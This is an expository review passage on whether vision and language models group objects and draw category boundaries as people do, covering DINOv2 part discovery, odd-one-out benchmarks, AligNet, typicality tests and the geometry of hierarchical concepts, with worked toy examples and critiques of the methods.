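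Errors at the edges are common, partly because the grid of patches doesn't follow the boundaries between parts. In *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that 21.9% of 26,459 patches contained more than one part. DINOv2's representations of patches near a boundary were also harder to assign to a single part. The team therefore used contrast in the image to divide each object into small regions, averaged DINOv2's features within each region, and clustered the regions.

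The researchers scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which checks whether pixels from the same part end up in the same cluster. Random clusters score about 0 and perfect ones 100. With 16 clusters on photographs of birds, the score rose from 35.1 for clusters of patches to 46.0 for clusters of regions. On faces, clusters of patches scored below 0.1, while clusters of regions scored 25.2. The same network can therefore seem to have almost no concept of facial parts or a rough one, depending on whether patches or regions are clustered. But some of the improvement came from the image itself, since the region boundaries did not depend on DINOv2's features. The researchers also had to choose the number of clusters in advance, so the method cannot show how finely the network itself divides an object.

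### Part concepts in DisParQ

The most detailed evidence comes from *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola et al., 2026), which trains a system to describe images in terms of recurring parts, using DINOv2's unchanged representations and no human labels. The system learns a dictionary of 1,024 concepts. For each image, it selects at most 16 of them and assigns every location to exactly one. It also records an attribute for each selected concept, such as the type of wheel. A decoder must reconstruct DINOv2's representation of the whole image from this description alone.

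The description of parts and attributes preserved nearly all the information needed to classify the image. A linear probe on the reconstruction identified the right ImageNet category 83.2% of the time, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2 itself. Without the attributes, accuracy fell by 12.2 points, so the parts and their locations alone are not enough to match DINOv2. These results do not show that DINOv2 itself recognises objects by their parts.

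The concepts also correspond to parts that people recognise. Pardyl and colleagues took a labelled part in one image and searched all the other images for the region with the most similar description. On PartImageNet, the closest match was the same part 79.7% of the time. A rule based only on which parts tend to occur together would have been right 43.9% of the time. In a user study, 120 participants saw examples of a concept and picked the matching region in a new image from four options. They chose correctly 69% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

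DisParQ scored much lower on other measures. Its mean IoU for parts was 35.9%, and when the team ranked all regions by similarity, its mean average precision was 30.5%. Mean average precision is high only if nearly all instances of a part rank above everything else. DisParQ's closest match is usually right, but many other instances of the same part rank low. We should expect this if the concepts are finer than the labels, with several concepts each covering some of the heads. One version of PDiscoFormer, a rival system that learns from class labels, had only 50 concepts. Its closest match was right less often, at 71.8%, but its mean average precision was higher, at 45.9%.

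The results also depend on the tool used to find concepts. DisParQ scored 16.3% on a measure of whether a concept covers the same part in every image. Sparse autoencoders, whose latents can break up across a region, scored between 4.4% and 9.8% when trained on the same DINOv2 features.

Whether DisParQ's concepts count as too fine also depends on the list of parts used for comparison. Pardyl and colleagues used 40 part labels. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) counts 609 part categories in PartImageNet, apparently because it treats the head of each kind of animal as a separate category. It also introduces a larger dataset with 3,308 categories. A concept that covers only the heads of certain dogs would be finer than the label "head" on the shortest list, but it could exactly match a label on a longer one.

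## Do vision models group things at the levels people use, from breed to animal?

A vision model may group the patches of a terrier into one object and still represent dogs as no more similar to fish than to furniture. Most vision models agree well with people about narrow classes, such as breeds, but poorly about broad ones, such as animals. Some of these models represent the broad categories, but the categories have little effect on which images the model represents as similar. Further training can largely correct this disagreement with people.

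### The odd-one-out task

In an odd-one-out task, a person or model picks the one of three items that least belongs with the other two. The choice also identifies the most similar pair. The task doesn't require naming a category, so it works even for networks trained without labels.

To get a network's answer, researchers take its representations of the three images and compute the similarity of each pair by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results (*x*·*y*). The image outside the most similar pair is the network's odd one out.

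Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, describe a triplet of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish. Most vision models pick the cat, because background colour and texture have more influence on their representations. Suppose a toy network has two entries, where the first is 1 for mammals and 0 for everything else, and the second measures how sandy the background is. It represents the fox as (1, 2), the starfish as (0, 2) and the cat as (1, 0), which gives:

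fox·starfish = 0 + 4 = 4

fox·cat = 1 + 0 = 1

starfish·cat = 0 + 0 = 0

The cat is the odd one out. If we triple the first entry and halve the second, the representations of the fox, starfish and cat become (3, 1), (0, 1) and (3, 0). The similarity is now 9 between fox and cat and 1 between fox and starfish, so the starfish becomes the odd one out. The network identified mammals perfectly in both cases, and the rescaling changed only how much that information counted toward similarity.

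The main source of human answers is THINGS, a dataset of about 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people on pictures of 1,854 objects. These objects can form just over a billion triplets, so people have judged fewer than one in 200 of them.

People also disagree, which limits how well any model can score. Suppose 60% of people pick the starfish, 30% the cat and 10% the fox. A model that picks the starfish will match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, which is the best possible score for that triplet. The noise ceiling is the average of these best scores over all triplets. For THINGS it is about 66.7%, while guessing gives 33.3%.

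Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares all the similarities at once. Researchers list how similar each pair of objects is according to people, make the same list for a network, and compute the correlation between the two lists. For 1,854 objects, each list has about 1.7 million entries. Most studies use a rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. RSA doesn't require any unit in the network to correspond to anything in a person's mind, but the correlation doesn't show which objects account for the differences between the lists.

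### Agreement at three levels

Because THINGS triplets are random, they usually show three quite different things and provide little information about finer distinctions. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced Levels, a dataset in which 473 people judged triplets of photographs from 717 categories. Coarse triplets show three different categories, class-boundary triplets show two images from one class and one from another, and fine-grained triplets show three images from a single class, such as one breed of dog. The fine-grained triplets test which differences people notice within a narrow class, not whether a model can tell breeds apart.

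Five people judged each triplet, and a model's answer counted as correct if it matched their most common answer. For comparison, the team measured how often one person's answer matched the majority of the other four. The preprint of the same title (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for each model.

| Model | Training | Coarse | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
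| ViT-S (small) | Human labels | 40.1% | 51.3% | 92.2% |
| ViT-B (medium) | Human labels | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| ViT-L (large) | Human labels | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| CapPa | Writing captions | 43.0% | 49.4% | 70.4% |
| SigLIP | Matching captions | 46.9% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
| DINOv1 | Matching crops | 52.4% | 62.9% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 | Matching crops | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| One person against the others | – | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |
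| Guessing | – | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The contrast between class-boundary and coarse triplets is sharpest for the three models trained on human labels. ViT-L does better than a typical person on class-boundary triplets but barely better than guessing on coarse ones. One likely reason is that its training penalized all wrong answers equally. Calling a terrier a teapot was penalized as much as calling it a poodle, so training did little to make the network place terriers nearer to poodles than to teapots. The smallest of the three models did best on both coarse and fine-grained triplets, so greater size did not help.

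ViT-B's representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. Given one photograph of a lizard as an example of an animal, the model could easily extend the category to a plant before a dog.

Training on language did not remove the problem. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Google models that handle both images and text. The models roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models in the table. Both date from 2025, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

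### How AligNet changes the representations

The team developed a method called AligNet to bring the models closer to human judgements. It uses the human answers to adjust one model, the teacher, which then produces far more training data for other models. Lampinen and Greff explain that when powerful models are trained directly on THINGS, they overfit its small set of images and lose earlier skills.

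The teacher is a large version of SigLIP. The researchers leave the network itself unchanged and fit a transformation of its representations:

*x*′ = *Wx* + *b*

Here *W* is a grid of weights and *b* is an offset. As in the toy example, the transformation can strengthen some information and weaken the rest. The researchers fit it to estimates of how people's answers would divide, so the teacher's probabilities should also be divided on a triplet that splits people. A penalty pushes *W* towards rescaling the whole representation evenly, which helps keep close neighbours close. The transformation raised the teacher's score on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%.

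Next, the researchers apply the teacher to about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and sort its representations into 500 clusters. They create ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. For every triplet, the teacher gives each pair a probability of being the most similar:

P(pair) = exp(*S*_pair) / Σ exp(*S*)

*S* is the similarity of a pair, and the sum runs over all three pairs. With the toy network's original similarities of 4, 1 and 0, the probability for fox and starfish is about 94%.

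Finally, the researchers adjust all the weights of another model, the student, to bring its probabilities *q* closer to the teacher's probabilities *p*. The loss for a triplet is:

*L* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

If the teacher gives the pair fox and cat 90%, fox and starfish 7%, and starfish and cat 3%, the toy network's loss is about 2.5. The loss would be 0 if the network's probabilities matched the teacher's. A second penalty keeps the student's weights near their original values, to preserve what it has already learned.

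After this training, every student scored between 65.7% and 68.6% on coarse triplets. Two comparisons in the preprint help explain why. In one, the researchers applied only a linear transformation fitted to THINGS, without changing the network. In the other, students copied a teacher not yet adjusted to human answers.

| Model | Unmodified | Linear transformation only | Copying unadjusted teacher | AligNet |
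|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.1% | 46.3% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| ViT-L | 35.5% | 41.8% | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| CapPa | 43.0% | 66.7% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 68.2% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% | 57.8% | 55.9% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 66.1% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

The linear transformation alone brought CapPa, SigLIP and DINOv2 to about the level of AligNet. These models must already have represented the broad distinctions, because a linear transformation can only reweight and recombine existing features. The transformation also worked on photographs it was not fitted to. It helped the three label-trained models much less. They may lack the broad distinctions in the layer tested, or represent them in a form that no linear transformation can extract.

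About 20 of the 32 points that ViT-B gained came from copying the unadjusted teacher, and so from SigLIP's existing representations rather than the human judgements. Copying the unadjusted teacher lowered DINOv2's score by 8 points, while copying the teacher adjusted with human judgements raised it.

All the AligNet models beat the human figure of 61.9%, which is possible because that figure is not an upper limit. Suppose three of five people pick the starfish and two pick the cat. A model that picks the starfish gets full credit. But each person who picked the cat disagrees with most of the other four, and each person who picked the starfish agrees with only half of them. A model that reliably gives the majority answer will therefore score higher than a typical person.

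Scores at the other levels changed less. Fine-grained scores after AligNet ranged from 58.9% to 62.9%, still below the human score of 65.9%, and DINOv1 did not improve. Class-boundary scores rose to between 93.1% and 94.2%. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On coarse triplets, where people took longest to respond, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and human response times rose from at most 0.18 to between 0.33 and 0.38.

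Representations of images from the same basic category, such as two breeds of dog, generally moved closer together, while those from different broad categories moved apart. In ViT-B, representations of lizards ended up near those of other animals. The researchers did not give the student models the category hierarchy, but the clusters used to build the triplets already reflected it.

The new structure also helped with other tasks. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tested how well the models could learn a class from one labelled photograph, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also rose on all four tests in which the training and test images came from different subgroups of the same broad classes. On photographs that networks tend to misclassify but people find easy, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains matter because a model could learn to imitate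 similarity judgements without getting better at recognising new cases.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that nine AligNet models matched human triplet choices 57.9% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the original versions. The AligNet models also better predicted activity in a high-level visual area of the brain.

### Training on eight broad classes

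Training AligNet's teacher takes millions of human judgements. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, tested whether networks trained from the start on only a few broad classes would develop human-like similarities without such judgements.

Mehta and Bonner created the classes using an existing network, such as CLIP. They found the direction along which the network's representations of ImageNet photographs varied most and divided the photographs at the median. In CLIP, this roughly separates natural objects from manufactured ones. Dividing them again along the direction with the next most variation gives four classes, and *n* directions give 2ⁿ. With eight classes, each contained between about 94,000 and 221,000 photographs. They then trained new networks from scratch on 2 to 64 classes, and others on ImageNet's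 original 1,000. Within each comparison, they kept the architecture, photographs and training settings the same.

They used RSA to measure how closely each network matched people's similarities, as estimated from the THINGS judgements. A simple network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes matched people better than the same network trained on 1,000 classes. It also beat every pretrained model they compared it with, including CLIP itself and DINOv3, though they did not include any AligNet models. The match improved for 82% of the 1,854 objects. Coarse training did at least as well as 1,000-class training in three more modern architectures. Coarse-trained networks that saw only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the total, still did better than the 1,000-class network trained on all of them.

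The content of the classes mattered as well as their number. When Mehta and Bonner derived the classes from raw pixels, which mostly reflect brightness and contrast, the resulting networks matched activity in high-level visual areas less well than an untrained network did. The classes have to follow distinctions that matter to people, so the experiment may have worked only because CLIP had already learned these distinctions from human captions.

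Two further tests make that unlikely. In one, the researchers chose eight classes by hand, one for each combination of natural or artificial, small enough to hold or larger, and indoor or outdoor. Networks trained on these classes still matched human similarity judgments better than 1,000-class networks, though slightly less well than networks trained on the CLIP-derived classes. In the other, the researchers took broad categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Networks trained on ten or more of these categories did better than the 1,000-class network, but those trained on two to four did not.

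It is less clear how much training on broad classes reduces a network's ability to make fine distinctions. A label with eight possible values carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 bits for one with 1,000. If terriers and poodles fall in the same class, training doesn't reward the network for telling them apart. Mehta and Bonner accept that fine-grained recognition needs more than a few broad distinctions, but they measured the coarse networks' accuracy only on the broad classes.

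Such a loss would barely change their main measure. THINGS has 205 living things, which form 20,910 pairs, or 1.2% of all pairs. A network could confuse many animals with one another and still score well, as long as it separated animals from food and vehicles.

AligNet shows that a model can gain broad structure without losing fine distinctions, since most of its student models became better at learning new classes from one example. A cruder adjustment, the linear transformation, raised ViT-S's coarse score by 6 points but lowered its fine-grained score by 8 and its class-boundary score by 7. A developer who needs a model to recognise both "animal" and "terrier" is therefore safer adding broad structure to a model that already makes fine distinctions than training only on broad classes.

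### What drives the match

Two systems can group the same things together for different reasons. To find the reasons, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, computed which item VGG-16, an older image classifier, would pick as the odd one out in each of 20 million triplets. They then scored every object on a limited number of dimensions to predict the network's choices, and did the same for the human choices in THINGS. The scores are never negative, and most are zero. The human choices required 68 dimensions and the network's required 70.

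Two experts classified the dimensions without knowing whether each came from humans or the network. Most human dimensions concerned meaning, such as being food. Far more of the network's dimensions concerned appearance, such as being round or green, or mixed appearance with meaning. Four other networks showed the same bias toward appearance, although it was weaker in CLIP.

The overall correlation between human and network similarities was 0.55, and a few pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80. But even closely matched dimensions differed in what they covered. One of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals, yet it was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh, so as a concept of "animal" it would have gaps and also be too broad. The network may have grouped cages with animals because photographs often show animals behind bars, just as they often show wolves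 in snow.

Common interpretability tools had not revealed this mismatch. Heat maps showed that the dimensions depended on sensible parts of the image, and pictures generated to score highly on a dimension fitted its label. Mahner and colleagues found the mismatch by looking for objects that scored high on the human dimension and low on the network's, or the reverse.

They also removed dimensions one at a time to see which ones determined each odd-one-out answer. In a sizable fraction of triplets, the network gave the same answer as people but relied on different dimensions. For example, a model might group a sheep with a tapir because both have grass behind them. It would then stop agreeing with people if the sheep were photographed indoors.

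Agreement on broad similarities may also make models easier for people to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that vision models that matched THINGS better had features that people could interpret more easily, with correlations of about 0.85. Agreement on fine-grained similarities was not reliably related to interpretability. But the reported p-values imply that the comparison covered only about six models, and the correlations with coarse judgements from Levels were lower and not statistically significant.

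### Abstract shapes and relations

People also group things by properties that have little to do with kinds, such as symmetry or being a matching pair. Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, tested more than 200 networks on three tasks in which the participant sees one item and picks its match from several options. The first task tested visual and semantic similarity, the second tested the regularity of shapes, and the third tested relations between things. In a typical relational problem, a pair of identical shapes matches another pair of identical shapes, even though the two pairs use different shapes.

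The researchers compared the networks with macaques, American children and adults, and Tsimane people from Bolivia. As the tasks became more abstract, both the networks' and the monkeys' answers differed more from those of adults. RSA nonetheless showed that the networks shared some structure with every human group. As with the toy network and the fox, a network may contain relevant structure that doesn't determine its answers. *Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025), another abstract of the study, reports that larger models sometimes did better on the geometric and relational tasks, but that size could weaken their agreement with people about meaning.

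More training data seems to close at least part of the gap between networks and people for shapes. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) compared how people and networks represent eleven four-sided shapes, from squares to irregular ones. The best networks' dissimilarities between shapes correlated with people's at close to 0.9, against a noise ceiling of 0.99. A model that described each shape by explicit properties, such as right angles and parallel sides, reached 0.68. The size of the training dataset predicted a network's match with people far better than its number of parameters did.

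The networks did less well when the shapes stood for something. In another task, Pajot and colleagues used images of 24 things, each shown as a photograph, a line drawing and a simple geometric composition, such as a fish made from an ellipse and a triangle. Networks were worse than people at matching the drawings to the photographs. A network can therefore represent a triangle much as people do without connecting it to a fish's tail.

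### Why similarity does not settle concept boundaries

People's similarity judgements depend on what else they are looking at. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Someone could reasonably group the canoe and cart as vehicles. But when people also saw a picture of a deer, they picked the canoe as the odd one out, because the pictures of the dog and the horse-drawn cart both contained animals.

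Born and colleagues trained a model to reweight its similarities according to such a context image. For the AligNet version of DINOv2, this raised agreement with human choices from 57.7% to 68.7%, while a fixed transformation reached 59.8%. A single set of distances therefore can't capture all the ways people group things. Category membership is usually more stable, since a picture of a deer can make the horse more noticeable without changing whether the cart is an animal.

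Even if context never mattered, odd-one-out answers would not show where a concept's boundaries lie. Given a starfish, a fox and a cat, people pick the starfish as the odd one out, even though all three are animals. Their choice shows only that they find the fox and the cat more like each other than like the starfish.

Suppose two models both place a dog, a frog, a starfish and a fern at 0, 2, 5 and 9 on a line, where smaller distances mean greater similarity, so they give the same answer to every triplet. But the first model counts everything below 7 as an animal, and the second counts only everything below 4. A rule against harming animals would protect the starfish only under the first model's concept.

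A poor score is just as hard to interpret. The toy network picked the cat as the odd one out, but a linear probe on its first entry would have separated mammals from everything else without error. An agent could use that entry to apply a rule about mammals correctly.

Despite their name, the class-boundary triplets in Levels don't fill this gap. The third image usually comes from a different category chosen at random, so a triplet is more likely to contrast two huskies with a teapot than with a wolf. High scores show that a model groups typical members of a class together, but they are weak evidence about borderline cases. To find the boundary, researchers have to ask whether a borderline item belongs to the category, as McCloskey and Glucksberg did when they asked people whether a stroke is a disease.

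## Do language models draw category boundaries where people do?

A language model has more information about people's categories than a vision model, which has to infer from pixels that a starfish belongs with foxes. The language model's training text contains the word "animal" and many sentences that apply it. Researchers still disagree about how well language models' categories match people's, and much of the disagreement comes from how they extract a category from the model. Two studies of the same network, Llama 3 70B, reached nearly opposite conclusions.

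### Sorting words into categories

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised the word lists from classic studies of typicality, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg. The lists contain 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, along with people's ratings of how good an example of its category each item is. The researchers compared these with the representations in more than 40 language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

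A language model first looks up a list of numbers for each word or word fragment, called a static embedding, which is the same in every sentence. Later layers adjust these numbers to fit the context. Shani and colleagues recorded both the static embeddings and the later representations, using short sentences such as "This is a chair."

They sorted the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, using k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means starts with one centre per cluster, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. They measured agreement between the clusters and the human categories by adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

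AMI is not a percentage of correct items. Suppose a toy model places eight animals on a line, roughly by how badly they fly:

| Robin | Sparrow | Crow | Bat | Penguin | Seal | Dog | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

People sort these eight animals into four birds and four mammals. K-means groups the bat with three of the birds and the penguin with the other three mammals. This matches people's sorting for six of the eight animals, but the adjusted mutual information (AMI) is only 0.08 because a random split into two groups of four does at least this well about half the time.

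The AMI in each model's best layer averaged about 0.55, well above chance. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models 100 times larger. Shani and colleagues also followed one model through training and found that most of the agreement appeared within the first fifth of the training steps.

They also report an average of about 0.45 for static embeddings, but this is hard to reconcile with a table in their appendix. It lists static scores for most of the models on each word list, and the highest is 0.29. Llama 3 70B scores between 0.01 and 0.03. The table also contains some error, because it gives negative values for normalised mutual information, which cannot be negative. The figure of 0.55 comes from later layers and may be unaffected.

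Shani and colleagues conclude that the models capture the boundaries of human categories, but clusters are no better evidence about boundaries than odd-one-out choices are. K-means assigns every item to a cluster, so it could group "stroke" with "measles" whether or not the model represents a stroke as a disease.

### Do models compress better than people?

The study's most striking claim is that language models organise concepts more efficiently than people do. Shani and colleagues base it on a score that adds the cost of a set of categories to the detail it loses:

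*L* = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. For *N* items in clusters of sizes *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on:

complexity = log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) Σ *n* log₂ *n*

For the eight animals in two clusters of four, this gives:

log₂ 8 − (4 log₂ 4 + 4 log₂ 4)/8 = 3 − 2 = 1 bit

Identifying one animal out of eight takes 3 bits. If the animals are split into two clusters of four, identifying one within its cluster takes 2 bits. Knowing the cluster therefore supplies 1 bit, which is the clustering's complexity. A single cluster of eight would have a complexity of 0 bits, and eight clusters of one would have 3.

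Distortion is the average squared distance between each item and the centre of its cluster, measured in the model's representation. The weight β sets how much distortion counts towards *L*, and Shani and colleagues used β = 1 for the main comparison. A lower *L* means a more efficient set of categories. Every model's clusters had a lower *L* than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues infer that models are biased towards statistical compression while people keep richer, less compact concepts.

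This comparison favours the models, because k-means reduces distortion in the same space where distortion is then measured. In the toy model, the k-means clusters have their centres at 1.5 and 8.5 and a distortion of 1.25. The human categories, with the penguin among the birds and the bat among the mammals, have a distortion of 7.25. Both sortings have a complexity of 1 bit, so *L* is 2.25 for the model and 8.25 for people, whose score is worse only because they didn't sort the animals by the model's distances.

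With the same number of clusters, human categories can at best match the lowest possible distortion. They could still score better on complexity if their sizes were more uneven than those of the model's clusters, but nothing about human concepts makes that likely. Shani and colleagues do not address this problem. One check would be to score one model's clusters in another model's space, such as BERT's in Llama's. If BERT's clusters also scored worse than Llama's, the gap between models and people would be weak evidence of anything particular to people. Another check would be to score both the human categories and the model's clusters in a space built from human similarity judgements, which would favour the human categories.

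*L* also seems only weakly related to a model's abilities. Across 13 models, its correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was −0.20 and not statistically significant. Shani and colleagues take this to suggest that compactness isn't the same as understanding. The result is equally a reason not to treat *L* as a measure of how well a model's concepts work.

### A weak test of typicality

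Shani and colleagues also tested whether the models represent a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. They measured the cosine similarity between the representations of each item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated it with people's typicality ratings. Cosine similarity is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For most models the correlation was below 0.2. Word2Vec, a much older method that gives each word one fixed vector, did better than nearly all of them, at 0.35 to 0.44. The correlations were usually even weaker in the layers where clusters best matched human categories.

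Cosine similarity depends on the whole representation, including information unrelated to typicality. Suppose a toy model represents each word with two numbers, the first for how good an example of a bird it is and the second for how often the word comes up in writing about gardens. "Bird" is (1, 0), "robin" is (0.9, 0.9) and "penguin" is (0.6, 0.1). The first number is higher for the robin than for the penguin, which matches how people rank them. But the cosine with "bird" is 0.71 for the robin and 0.99 for the penguin, so on this test the model would appear to rank them the opposite way from people.

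Static embeddings are also a problem for uncommon words, which many current models split into fragments. The items in this study had about two fragments each, on average, in most model families. Shani and colleagues averaged the fragments' embeddings, but a fragment of "cockatoo" carries little information about cockatoos until later layers combine it with the rest of the word. But they found no relation between the number of fragments and their results, so word splitting probably isn't the whole explanation.

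The low correlations therefore show that typicality isn't the main thing determining distances between these word vectors, but the models may still represent it. The results also don't cover the most capable models. The method needs access to a model's internal vectors, so Shani and colleagues tested no closed frontier models, and the open models they used date from early 2025 or before.

### Inferring a concept from its definition

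In *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B definitions instead of single words. Each prompt contained a few examples of definitions paired with words, followed by a definition, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the model had to produce the word. They took the model's representation just before it produced its answer.

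The definitions covered the 1,854 objects in THINGS. The model gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time with one example and 89.5% of the time with 24. Xu and colleagues also checked that it wasn't just copying from the examples. When they included an example that paired the definition they were asking about with a meaningless symbol, the model at first repeated the symbol. As they added correct examples for other objects, it switched to the right word.

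Next, they compared the representations with human judgements. The results contrast sharply with the typicality test, even though the model is the same.

| Test | Llama 3 70B | Older word vectors | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality ratings (correlation) | 0.15–0.16 | 0.35–0.44 | Shani and colleagues |
| Similarity ratings for word pairs (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 | Xu and colleagues |
| Odd-one-out choices | 63.2% | 48.1% | Xu and colleagues |
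| Assigning objects to human categories | 92.3% | 77.9% | Xu and colleagues |

The noise ceiling for the odd-one-out choices was 67.7%. Xu and colleagues describe the language model as close to this ceiling, while a later version of the paper, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), emphasises that the model stayed below it. The unmodified vision models did worse than the language model on similar triplets from THINGS, even though people had made their choices by looking at pictures.

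The representations also contained distinctions within categories. Xu and colleagues used them to predict where people would place members of a category on a scale, such as animals on a scale of speed. The correlation between predictions and people's placements was above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and scale, and the median was 0.82. A model that can rank animals by size and speed has much of the information people use to judge typicality, though typicality wasn't among the scales mentioned.

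Two features of the design probably inflate the model's score. First, definitions often name a broader category, as when a dictionary calls a robin a songbird, so the model may have taken the category from the definition instead of inferring it. The older word vectors did not use definitions. Second, Xu and colleagues matched each object to a prototype of each human category, whereas k-means was not given the categories. The 92% figure therefore shows that the human categories are easy to recover once someone specifies them, but not that the model's representations naturally fall into those categories.

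Xu and colleagues caution that a model may not use these representations when it writes ordinary text. This matters for stated goals because an instruction such as "don't harm animals" usually doesn't define its words. The experiment doesn't show that an agent given only a word uses the concept it would have inferred from a definition.

### Why answers and geometry can disagree

Other researchers study a model's answers rather than its internal numbers. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Du and colleagues (2025) analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about the THINGS objects from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also handles images. For each of the three, they fitted 66 dimensions that predicted the choices, much as Mahner and colleagues did for a vision model. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related". The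 models' dimensions aligned strongly with the human ones and matched activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places.

These 66 dimensions summarise the models' choices, not activity inside the networks, and the method can't show whether anything in ChatGPT-3.5 corresponds to them. A model's answers could therefore look human even if the distances between its internal vectors don't. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), an early comparison, found roughly this in GPT-3. A space built from the model's answers to triplets accounted for 80% of the variation in distances estimated from human triplets. Vectors taken from GPT-3's hidden layers matched people less well than a space built from its answers about objects' features.

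Such a gap can arise for two reasons. First, a distance gives every entry of the representation a fixed weight, but the layers that produce an answer can use just the few entries that matter for the question. Second, the question supplies context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out that a tomato and milk go together as food if the third item is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine. A model that sees all three words can adjust to the third, but distances between representations recorded one word at a time stay the same.

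A model's answers can also match people's judgments better than its underlying concepts do. Psychology textbooks discuss robins and penguins at length, so a model could answer questions about typical birds from what it has read and still not treat penguins as atypical in other tasks. Good answers to direct questions are evidence that a model has the information, and distances between its internal representations are evidence about how prominent that information is. An agent applying a rule during a task might depend on either.

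### Is "mammal" at right angles to "animal"?

None of these measures describes how a model might represent the fact that every mammal is an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a geometric account. They start from the way a language model chooses its next word. Each word *y* in the vocabulary has an output vector *g*(*y*), the context so far gives a vector *l*, and the model computes:

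P(*y*) ∝ exp(*l*·*g*(*y*))

Suppose adding a vector for "animal" to *l* makes the next word more likely to be an animal. Park and colleagues require that it do nothing else, so it must not make "dog" more likely relative to "parrot". Every animal word must therefore have the same product with the "animal" vector, which means the step from "animal" to "mammal" is orthogonal, or at right angles, to the "animal" vector.

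In three dimensions, "animal" could be (1, 0, 0), "mammal" (1, 1, 0) and "bird" (1, 0, 1). The step from "animal" to "mammal" is then (0, 1, 0), and the step from "bird" to "mammal" is (0, 1, −1). Both have a dot product of 0 with "animal". In a model built this way, moving along either step would change which kind of animal the model is likely to mention, but not how likely it is to mention an animal.

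Park and colleagues tested the prediction on more than 900 concepts from WordNet's noun hierarchy, using the output vectors of Gemma and Llama 3. They first whitened the vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. The cosine between each concept and the step to one of its subcategories was close to 0, as predicted. When they shuffled the vectors, the pattern disappeared.

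In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected that almost any set of words would produce this result. They ran the same code on made-up categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus", and found the same right angles. The right angles appeared again when they replaced Gemma's output vectors with random ones from an untrained model. "Joy" was also at right angles to "sadness", though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

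Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to orthogonal. The cosine between two random vectors in *n* dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions, so the cosine is typically about 0.02 above or below 0. Whitening brings the vectors even closer to orthogonal.

Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of six letters whose vectors are all orthogonal and have length 1. They call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs", call *d*, *e* and *f* "rubes", and make *a* a kind of blegg called a "lant". They define the "blegg" vector as the sum *a* + *b* + *c*, which does not quite work, because its product with the step to "lant" is −2. Park and colleagues' definition fixes the vector's length and gives the average instead:

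blegg = (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3

blegg·(lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

With this correction the objection holds. A meaningless hierarchy passes the test perfectly.

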